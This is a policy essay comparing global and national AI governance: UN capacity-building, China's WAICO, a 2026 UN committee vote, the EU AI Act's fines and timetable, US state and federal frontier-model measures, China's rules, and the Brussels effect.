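Offers to help developing countries with AI are much easier to document than their results. In September 2024, four months before the Biden administration left office, the US State Department and eight American technology companies announced a partnership worth more than $100 million to spread AI skills, data and computing power in developing countries. According to Mills, China's "AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All" offers developing countries training and technical resources.

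The UN's usual method is to ask its agencies to do more. International Diplomat reports, for example, that a resolution led by Tajikistan invites the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO, the UN's technology office and its Technology Bank for the least developed countries to help states set up AI capacity-building programmes. Such an invitation brings no new budget, so the agencies must fund the work from existing money or from donors.

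The advisory body anticipated this problem in 2024, when two of its seven proposals were for a capacity development network and a global AI fund. Governments quickly created the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, which cost little, but in July 2026, almost two years after the report, Guterres was still promising recommendations on the fund.

Some governments cannot be sure of attending the meetings. Zambia abstained in the November 2026 vote because nobody had secured the resources for developing and least developed countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue, according to EconoTimes. A few dozen air fares and hotel rooms cost far less than a data centre, so if donors have not covered those, promises of shared computing power deserve some scepticism.

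When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members in February 2026, the Chinese delegate also urged them to treat capacity building as a "core issue", according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Panel cannot run training programmes, but it can report on which ones work. That would help donors, who have little evidence to guide them.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

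China has meanwhile built its own organisation for AI cooperation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. No country formally announced that it would join until representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. No G7 member signed. Guterres attended the ceremony.

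Eight more states signed two weeks later: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That made 37 signatories, a little under a fifth of the UN's membership.

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its general aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body of communications authorities in former Soviet states, includes wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's objectives. The mandate therefore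 covers ethics, access and safety, as the UN texts do.

WAICO has a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can also admit observers, as SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* explains. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, calls WAICO a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the OECD's principles.

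Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, thinks WAICO could matter legally because its organs might issue binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty each time. If they did, he asks whether the UN could leave WAICO out of the preparations for its own Dialogue, or ignore WAICO's work when drafting a legal instrument. He leaves open whether China will use the organisation to influence discussions at the UN, as has been suggested.

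WAICO seems much more likely to begin with training courses and cheap access to Chinese models than with binding rules. Governments do not usually give a new organisation the power to make such rules early on, and Beijing has no obvious reason to want outside limits on its own companies. Binding rules would be a bigger step than WAICO's critics sometimes allow, because they would apply to China too.

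Most governments must ratify a treaty after signing it, often with a vote in parliament, before the state becomes a full party to it. The Chinese ministry already calls the first 29 signatories founding members. CRI's *Cina* (2026), from China's state radio, reported the day after the ceremony that Beijing wanted the organisation fully operating as soon as possible.

It is less clear whether WAICO is confined to civilian AI. The Assembly's 2024 and 2025 resolutions explicitly cover only the non-military domain. Neither the ministry's list of aims for WAICO nor the summary in CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions civilian or military uses. The emphasis on access and public benefit suggests civilian work, but it does not exclude military uses, let alone commit members to keep what they learn away from their armed forces.

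### The Second Committee vote of November 2026

Russia's draft in the Second Committee was limited to civilian AI from the start. It had 13 paragraphs, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026) in Parlamentskaya Gazeta, a newspaper published by Russia's parliament. The draft would have the Assembly support the Panel and the Dialogue and review their first year. It also affirmed the UN's central role in coordinating the global discussion of AI.

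Most of the rest of the draft was about development. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from a Russian legal news agency, lists technology transfer, stronger technical capacity, cultural and linguistic diversity, "digital sovereignty" and an end to digital inequality. The draft also opposed making AI the exclusive privilege of a few states or companies, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. One clause required respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. North Korea put its name to that clause, which suggests that such wording commits a government to little.

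The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, which Mills calls the deepest split on AI that the UN has recorded. Supporters included China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Qatar and Mexico. The United States, the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay were among the opponents.

The figure of 47 abstentions, which EconoTimes takes from the UN's press release, is more likely to be right than the 42 in Kommersant and other Russian outlets. It means that 183 delegations took part, the same number as in the vote on sand and dust storms in the same release, whereas 42 would mean that five of them sat out the AI vote. EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade resolution, so it may have copied the number from one vote to the other by mistake. The outcome of the AI vote is the same with either figure.

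#### Why the United States and the EU objected

The American delegation said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others, an objection that was at least partly about open source. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, told the committee that negotiators had complained of too much attention to open-source technology, according to RAPSI. They had also accused Russia of opening a parallel negotiation and of quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva Dialogue. Chumakov said his delegation had removed the most problematic passages.

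The EU objected for a different reason. Ireland, speaking for its members, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. That commitment was probably the compromise behind resolution 79/325. CADE reports that one draft in those negotiations provided for an Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious, and the next replaced it with a negotiated declaration. Governments finally dropped the declaration too and agreed that the Dialogue's common understandings would feed into the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. From the EU's point of view, Russia was now asking a committee to settle by majority vote some of what governments had agreed to leave for 2027.

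Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its concerns mainly procedural. Mexico shared some of these concerns but voted yes and asked others to respect the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue.

Russia replied that its draft did not duplicate anything. Chumakov said Moscow had not meant to split the consensus and that some states did not want to endorse help for developing countries or concern about the concentration of technology. In Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), he said Western governments were using pretexts to delay decisions, especially on technology sharing and development assistance.

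The EU's voting record does not fit that accusation well. In 2025 the same committee approved a text on information technology for development by 174 votes to 2, with Argentina and the United States against and Israel abstaining, according to the United Nations. European governments were thus willing to vote for a text on development and digital technology a year before the Russian one, and something in the Russian text or its timing changed their position.

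The accusation is more convincing against the United States. The country voted against several other drafts on development that week, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports, and was one of three states to oppose the resolution on trade. It now votes against Second Committee drafts so often that a vote against one is little evidence of its position on AI in particular.

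The draft goes to the plenary in December 2026.

### Does the language of development serve its sponsors?

Critics suspect that Russia and China talk about development to gain influence, and Russia's record gives them good reason to. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia voted against UN resolutions on military AI in 2025. A year later Russia wanted the UN to have a central role in AI, provided that the discussion excluded military uses. Russia is at war and gives up nothing by taking this position. "Digital sovereignty" can mean both a country's ability to run its own services and a state's freedom to censor the internet without foreign criticism.

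China has more to offer and more to gain. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, so a UN endorsement of open source would help them find users. An organisation headquartered in Shanghai gives Chinese officials regular contact with ministers from dozens of countries where Beijing and Washington are competing for partners.

A sponsor with its own interests can still be right about the facts. Whoever points it out, 118 countries are outside the main initiatives and computing power is concentrated. Cuba told the committee that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and in writing its rules, and Cuba's alliances do not make that less true. The United States used similar language when it led resolution 78/265, presumably with its own companies and standards in mind, and those interests did not lead anyone to doubt that digital divides exist.

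The vote suggests that many poorer countries keep the two questions apart. The Group of 77 has 134 members, and the Russian draft received 79 votes in total, so at least 55 members did not support it. The trade resolution in the same batch won 134 votes. Many governments that want help with AI therefore chose not to back the Russian draft, and Zambia abstained because the promises in it had no funding. Others, such as India, Brazil and Mexico, voted for it without becoming clients of Moscow.

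Suspicion of the sponsor is therefore a reason to read the wording closely, especially on open source and sovereignty, but a weak reason to reject the aim. A better test is what the sponsor will pay for. Russia's draft emphasised technology transfer but named no fund, and WAICO has yet to show how much computing power or training its members will get, or on what terms. The same test applies to Western governments, which voted against the Russian text on largely procedural grounds. They could answer the charge of indifference quite cheaply by paying for developing countries to attend the New York Dialogue in May 2027.

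## Binding rules made by states and blocs

National and EU laws put duties on the companies and public bodies that build or use AI. Authorities check whether they comply, and can demand documents, enter offices, impose fines and take a product off the market. By contrast, a government that ignores a General Assembly resolution on AI faces no penalty. By late 2026 the EU, China and several American states had binding rules on AI. The US federal government had no comparable statute, but that summer it stopped or delayed the public release of models from two companies.

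### The EU AI Act

The AI Act works much like the EU's rules on toys or medical devices. A company must meet certain requirements before it sells a product in the EU. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers inside and outside the EU. The Act does not cover military or defence uses.

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, sets out:

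- **Unacceptable risk:** nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases.
- **High risk:** uses that can seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as marking exams, sorting job applications, scoring borrowers and assisting in surgery.
- **Limited risk:** mainly chatbots and generators of images, sound or text, whose makers must let people know that they are dealing with AI or its output.
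- **Minimal risk:** everything else, such as spam filters, with no new duties.

Most of the Act's obligations apply to high-risk systems. A firm that sells software for sorting CVs, for example, will have to assess its risks, check the training data for bias, keep logs and technical records, and design the product so that a person can overrule it. The firm must then declare that the software conforms to the Act and enter it in an EU database. For most uses on the high-risk list, firms assess conformity themselves. Outside bodies mainly examine biometric systems and products that already need independent certification.

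#### General-purpose models

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is hard to place in this scheme because it has many uses with very different risks. EU legislators therefore wrote separate duties for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. As a rough guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video.

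Stricter duties begin at 10^25 training operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The Act presumes that models above this level match the most advanced ones and pose "systemic risk". Their providers must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than its training suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

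The EU exempts developers who publish their models' weights under a free licence from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. Companies can therefore publish very capable open models if they do the same testing as other developers. Companies that adapt an existing model are mostly exempt from these duties too, because the Commission treats them as providers only if the change took more than a third of the original training compute.

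#### Fines and withdrawals

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*), and can fine a provider that fails to comply.

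Other parts of the Act have their own ceilings on fines. Steptoe's *What Are the Risks in Case of Non-Compliance* (2024) lists three levels for AI systems, the highest of which, for banned practices, is 7 per cent of turnover or €35 million.

The EU strengthened enforcement in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law made the AI Office, a department of the Commission, the only supervisor for most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office's officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if necessary. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a further penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each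 day it refuses.

These powers are substantial, but the AI Office can enter premises only within the EU, and the leading American developers train their models elsewhere. To oversee those companies, it will depend mostly on documents, access to their models and the threat of fines.

#### The postponed timetable

The same amending law delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those rules were due to apply.

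| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; generators already on the market must mark their output |
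| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, and engineers need a standard for measuring that. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, only in October 2026. Several member states were also late in setting up authorities to enforce the rules.

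The delay may last beyond the dates in the table. High-risk systems already on the market before those dates don't have to comply until their makers change the design significantly, and companies may keep selling new units of the same model. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The effect of this exemption depends on what counts as a significant change, since developers update most AI products often.

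Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU mainly gave itself more time. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments did not fix this. She is largely right about those demands, although the EU did narrow the definition of a safety component and move machinery to a separate law. But the new ban and the AI Office's inspection powers are more than cosmetic. On balance, the EU relaxed its rules for ordinary businesses while preparing to enforce those for the largest AI companies.

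### State laws in the United States

Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models, so states have legislated first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

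Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable. It mainly turns voluntary safety policies, which several developers had already published, into promises that the state can enforce. A $1 million penalty is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so public embarrassment probably deters companies more than the fine does.

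New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is broadly similar, but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and address a weakness in the other two laws, which leave the state to rely mostly on companies' own accounts of their precautions.

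In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so state AI laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

### Federal pre-release testing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked officials to design a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, officials had 60 days to decide how to identify "covered frontier models" and to arrange government access to them for 30 days before launch. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

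Ten days later the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Paul, Weiss (2026), Anthropic could not easily tell who was a foreign national, so it suspended access for everyone, three days after the models' public release. News reports suggested that the government and a company using the models had found a way around some of the safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

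OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 in late June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

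*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, calls this a "de facto" licensing system, meaning that companies now need the government's approval in practice, whatever the order says. Conner also wrote the piece for the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, so the two pieces are not independent judgments. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

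The argument for calling it licensing is that OpenAI waited for approval, as an applicant for a licence would. OpenAI had no legal duty to limit its launch, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so a request from the same government was hard to refuse.

"Licensing" may be the wrong word, however, because the government formally restricted only one company's models, and did so after their release. A licensing system also has published criteria and a right of appeal, so the word may make the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. Just Security, another legal site, points out that the president could not lawfully have required licences without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. A company might win such a case and still lose months of sales, which helps explain why OpenAI chose to cooperate.

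Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers, what a model must do to pass or whether officials treat competitors equally. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and court review. That would bring the American system closer to the European one, where companies can read the rules and challenge fines in court.

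### China's rules

China regulates AI through a series of targeted measures. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China but exempt research and internal use by companies. Providers must obtain training data lawfully, protect users' personal information and keep out content the state forbids, including anything that threatens "core socialist values".

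A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative services had registered with the national internet regulator. In effect, a public chatbot needs approval in advance, which the EU does not require for general-purpose models. Officials can order a provider to correct violations or suspend its service, and can have non-compliant foreign services blocked.

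Since September 2025, China has also required providers to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Some labels must be visible to users, such as a caption on a video, and others sit in the file's metadata, where software can read them. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic. These rules took effect eleven months before the comparable EU duty to mark AI output.

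Chinese law restricts model output more than European law does. It gives citizens far fewer rights they could use against the state, and its censorship requirements do little to prevent the catastrophes that SB 53 addresses. Regulators could also use China's registration process to test for dangerous capabilities, but so far they have used it mainly to control content.

China has no general AI law yet. The government put one on its legislative agenda in 2023 but later moved towards narrower rules. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The new legislation may again consist of several separate laws.

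### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty, so it binds governments and leaves them to regulate companies. Its parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must give people a way to complain when an AI system has seriously affected their rights, and require some assessment of risks. The treaty does not cover national defence.

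The Council of Europe's AI treaty is open to non-member states. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign it, in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in early 2025. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. A year after the first signatures, it had more than a dozen signatories but no ratifications. The United States looks unlikely to ratify it under an administration that rejects global governance of AI.

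The treaty is weakest on private companies. Governments must apply its rules to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For the rest of the private sector, a government may apply the treaty's obligations directly or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". Negotiators chose this wording partly to keep the United States' support, and it lets a government with very light regulation argue that it complies. The treaty also sets no fines and creates no court or inspectorate. Parties report to a conference of the other parties, which can discuss a poor record but has no power to punish it.

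For EU members, the convention adds little to the AI Act. It could matter more in countries without an AI law, where ratification would give citizens and opposition parties a legal commitment they could cite.

### How one jurisdiction's rules reach others

Foreign companies obey EU law when they sell in the EU because they have to. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, used the term "Brussels effect" for what often happens next: companies apply the EU's rules to their products everywhere, because a single standard is cheaper than several. Other governments may then copy the rules, sometimes at the urging of companies that already follow them. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020) Bradford gives five conditions:

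- **Market size:** the jurisdiction has so many customers that companies cannot afford to leave.
- **Regulatory capacity:** its authorities have the expertise and powers to enforce the rules.
- **Strict standards:** its rules are stricter than others', so a company that meets them usually complies elsewhere too.
- **Inelastic targets:** whatever it regulates cannot move abroad to escape. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can leave.
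- **Non-divisible products:** making a separate version for each market is impossible or too expensive.

The EU has about 450 million consumers, and most large AI companies have stayed in its market. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

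Some companies have nevertheless withheld or delayed products in the EU. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models under terms that barred companies and individuals based in the EU from using them directly, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU about five months after their American launch. It had blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, not the AI Act, so the delay is weak evidence about the Act. Both cases suggest that companies value the European market but are willing to withhold or delay products there.

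Regulatory capacity is harder to judge, because the Commission has been able to fine model providers for only four months. The AI Office's legal powers are among the strongest of any AI regulator in the world. But legislators saw a need to require adequate resources for the office in the European Parliament and Council's regulation, and the missing standards show how far preparation had fallen behind the law.

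The EU still has the most demanding general law on AI, but it is not the strictest on every point, and its rules for high-risk systems don't yet apply. China requires approval before a public chatbot launches, and Illinois will require annual audits. In June 2026, a US government order cut off access to Fable 5, a frontier model, almost overnight for users around the world, including European customers. Complying with EU law may therefore not be enough for a frontier developer operating elsewhere.

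The EU AI Act does better at targeting something companies cannot easily move. Its duties depend on whether a company offers a model in the EU, so a company can avoid them only by giving up its European customers, not by moving an office or data centre to another country. The European Commission also counts a model as being on the EU market if a company uses it internally for an essential part of a service to others.

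Whether AI products are divisible depends on which part a rule concerns. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a company is unlikely to train a second one for Europe. If it tests the model for dangerous capabilities or removes copyrighted material from the training data to satisfy the EU, American users benefit too. The software around the model is much easier to vary. A developer can add a label or switch off a feature for European users only, and a seller of hiring software can keep detailed logs for its customers in Germany but not for those in Texas.

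Anthropic's suspension of its models in June shows that even software can be hard to withhold from only some users. The company could have blocked users by country, but the American order concerned nationality, which Anthropic could not readily check. A narrow national rule therefore had a worldwide effect without needing other governments' agreement.

The Brussels effect on companies is likely to be strongest for the EU's rules on frontier models and weakest for its rules on high-risk uses. Even for frontier models, the effect is hard to separate from other causes. Leading developers had begun to publish safety frameworks before the EU required any, and California now asks for similar documents. A company that writes one framework for both may be responding to California's rules as much as to the EU's.

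Either of the two largest AI powers could also make it harder for companies to comply with the other's rules or Europe's. Under the AI Act, the Commission may demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the EU could fine a company for complying with the framework.

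Other governments have borrowed from the Act, though usually with lighter penalties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and loans, but its fines reach only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Vietnam adopted a law in December 2025 that sorts AI systems into tiers of risk, and Brazil's Senate had passed a similar bill a year earlier. Colorado enacted rules for high-risk systems in 2024 but postponed them in 2025.

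Not all governments followed the EU's approach. Japan's AI law of 2025 promotes research and adoption and contains no penalties, while Canada's proposed law on high-impact systems lapsed when Parliament was suspended in January 2025. Governments that did borrow the EU's categories can no longer look to Europe to see how they work in practice. South Korea's duties for high-impact AI took effect almost two years before the EU's high-risk rules will, so European regulators may instead learn from South Korea's experience.

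## What is gained and lost between global and national rule-making

The clearest difference between national and global rule-making is the trade-off between enforcement and representation. A government that writes its own AI law can take a product off the market, but it answers only to its own citizens, who may be a small share of the people the product affects. At the United Nations, every government has a say, but none can enforce the outcome. The two approaches differ less in speed than people often assume, since the EU has been slower than the UN.

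### Six criteria

| Criterion | What it measures | UN texts on AI | EU and national laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceability | Whether an authority can detect a breach and punish or stop it | No inspections or penalties | Strong in large markets, weak in small ones |
| Speed | Time from a new problem to a working rule or institution | Under three years to the Panel's first report | From days (US export order) to more than six years (EU high-risk rules) |
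| Fit to local conditions | Whether a rule suits a country's languages, institutions and budget | Vague enough to suit almost anyone | Good at home, uncertain for countries that copy the law |
| Coverage of cross-border harm | Whether a rule deals with harm that begins in another country | Worldwide in scope, but without duties | Mostly limited to companies that operate or sell in the territory |
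| Representation | Whether the people a rule affects had a say in it, at least through their government | All 193 members | The lawmakers' own citizens at most |
| Resistance to capture | How hard it is for one power to dictate, block or exploit a rule | Good against dictation, poor against obstruction | Poor when the law belongs to the dominant power |

How quickly rules are made depends less on the number of countries involved than on the procedure. China's measures on generative AI took effect less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June 2026 a US Commerce Department order took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its core high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027. Chinese and American officials were quick partly because they kept public debate short, and the Americans also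 published no criteria.

UN texts fit local conditions only because their rules are vague enough to suit any country. A national law can be more exact, but it suits the people who wrote it. China's content rules, for example, fit local politics closely but do little for citizens who want to read material that the rules restrict.

Neither approach handles cross-border harm well. If criminals used an American model to shut down a hospital in Kenya, Kenyan regulators could not enter the developer's offices in San Francisco. California's law requires the developer to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, but that office has no duty to warn Kenya's government. The UN would be the natural place to create a duty to warn other governments. Guterres has asked countries to share such information, but members are not required to do so.

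The UN represents governments, so it gives little influence to people whose government ignores them. EU citizens elect the European Parliament, so they have more influence over the AI Act than most of the world's population has over a General Assembly resolution.

Powerful states can capture global and national rule-making in different ways. At the UN, no single member can impose a text on AI, but a large one can weaken the work by staying away or withholding money. Outside powers can more easily dictate national law. *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, describes American pressure on the EU, through tariffs and other measures, to ease its digital rules.

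### One model in Paris, Nairobi and Shanghai

A large Californian developer might offer the same frontier model to the public in three cities, with revenue and training compute above the thresholds in both Californian and EU law.

| Place | Main binding rules | Who can fine it | Who had a say in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (home) | SB 53 | The state's attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | California |
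| Paris | AI Act; GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The European Commission, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover; national data protection authorities, up to 4 per cent | France and the other EU members |
| Nairobi | Data Protection Act (2019) | Kenya's data protection commissioner, up to 5 million shillings (roughly $40,000) or 1 per cent of turnover, whichever is lower | Kenya |
| Shanghai | Measures on generative AI; labelling rules; Personal Information Protection Law | Chinese regulators, up to 5 per cent of turnover for grave privacy breaches | China |

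Kenya published an AI strategy in 2025, but its clearest legal power over a foreign developer comes from its data protection law. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the European Commission's maximum fine under the AI Act is at least 15,000 times the maximum under that Kenyan law. Kenya could try to block the developer's service instead, but that would hurt Kenyan users more than the developer.

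The Kenyan government joined the consensus on resolution 79/325 and helped adopt UNESCO's Recommendation, but neither binds the developer. The AI Act and SB 53 do bind it, and Kenya had no say in either. Kenyan users still gain something from the AI Act through the Brussels effect, but they have no claim on the European regulator, which doesn't have to investigate if the model gives them harmful medical advice in Swahili.

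In practice, the model would probably not be available in Shanghai. The Star reports that no lasting American restriction stops US developers from serving Chinese customers, but that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models. A developer that did want to enter China would have to change its model's answers on subjects the state censors to pass the content security tests that the news site Domino Theory describes. Residents of Shanghai and Paris would therefore be using slightly different versions of the model.

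The US federal government can also interfere in all three cities. None of the three governments had a say in the export order of June 2026, and none could have appealed it.

### One central body or many

Kenya's position is a good argument for making more of the rules in a body where Kenya has a vote. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to weigh that idea in *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020). They thought a central body could carry more political weight and spare governments the cost of following many forums. It could also discourage forum shopping, in which a government takes its proposal to whichever body is most likely to accept it.

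They also warned that a central body may be slow, and hard to adapt once members have agreed on its design. Its terms may be shallow, because each additional country that must agree can remove something it dislikes. Trade talks show how slow agreement can become. In 1947 it took 23 countries about seven months to agree on a first round of tariff cuts under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, while the Uruguay Round, with more than 120 participants and a much longer agenda, took over seven years.

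Natorski cites a 2023 survey by Maas and José Jaime Villalobos that mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Governments have since created several bodies but given none of them central authority, so the predictions about centralisation are only partly testable.

Major powers have engaged in forum shopping. The United States voted against the UN Panel's membership in February 2026 and seven months later won consensus for its own principles at a G20 meeting it hosted. China founded WAICO. Russia took a draft to the Second Committee while the Dialogue's follow-up was still under way. A central body probably would not have prevented any of this, since nobody can oblige a major power to use one. Forum shopping can also be useful, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp recognised. It allowed 22 countries to call in September for mandatory testing of frontier models without waiting for the whole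 UN to agree, which would have taken a long time.

Following many forums has proved hard for governments with few staff or little money. Tanner and colleagues list a G7 summit, the Geneva Dialogue, two other UN technology meetings and a conference in Shanghai, all within roughly six weeks in the summer of 2026. A ministry with three people working on AI cannot prepare properly for all of them. Zambia complained that nobody had funded poorer countries' attendance at the next Dialogue, which is only one of the many forums.

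The EU is a better test than the UN of whether centralised rule-making is slow and brittle, because it has central rules that bind 27 countries. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so legislators had to add one during the negotiations. But the EU has also shown that a central system can adapt. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law to postpone the high-risk rules, and it was in force eight months later.

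Cihon, Maas and Kemp expected fragmentation to persist and recommended watching whether the separate bodies would organise themselves. There are some signs that this is happening. Tanner and colleagues report that California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, and mention efforts to spread the OECD's existing classification of incidents alongside the G7's reporting framework. Officials can agree on these technical matters without settling who leads in AI, and they are probably also the matters best suited to a central body. Every regulator would benefit from a single worldwide definition of a serious incident. A worldwide regulator, however, would need powers that neither the United States nor China shows any sign of granting, and Cihon, Maas and Kemp warned that a badly designed one might be worse than none.

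### Do governments race to the bottom?

Fragmentation would matter less if each government regulated well on its own, but many people fear that competition prevents this. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the problem the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

The logic is a prisoner's dilemma. Two rival governments might both prefer that both regulate, but each fears that if it regulates alone, the other will pull ahead. Both therefore hold back and live with more accidents and misuse. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, finds this reasoning in both countries and among companies. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The same year, Congress considered but did not pass a ten-year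 ban on state AI laws.

Abiri argues that giving up regulation makes strategic sense only if a lead in AI lasts, rules seriously slow innovation, and racing ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

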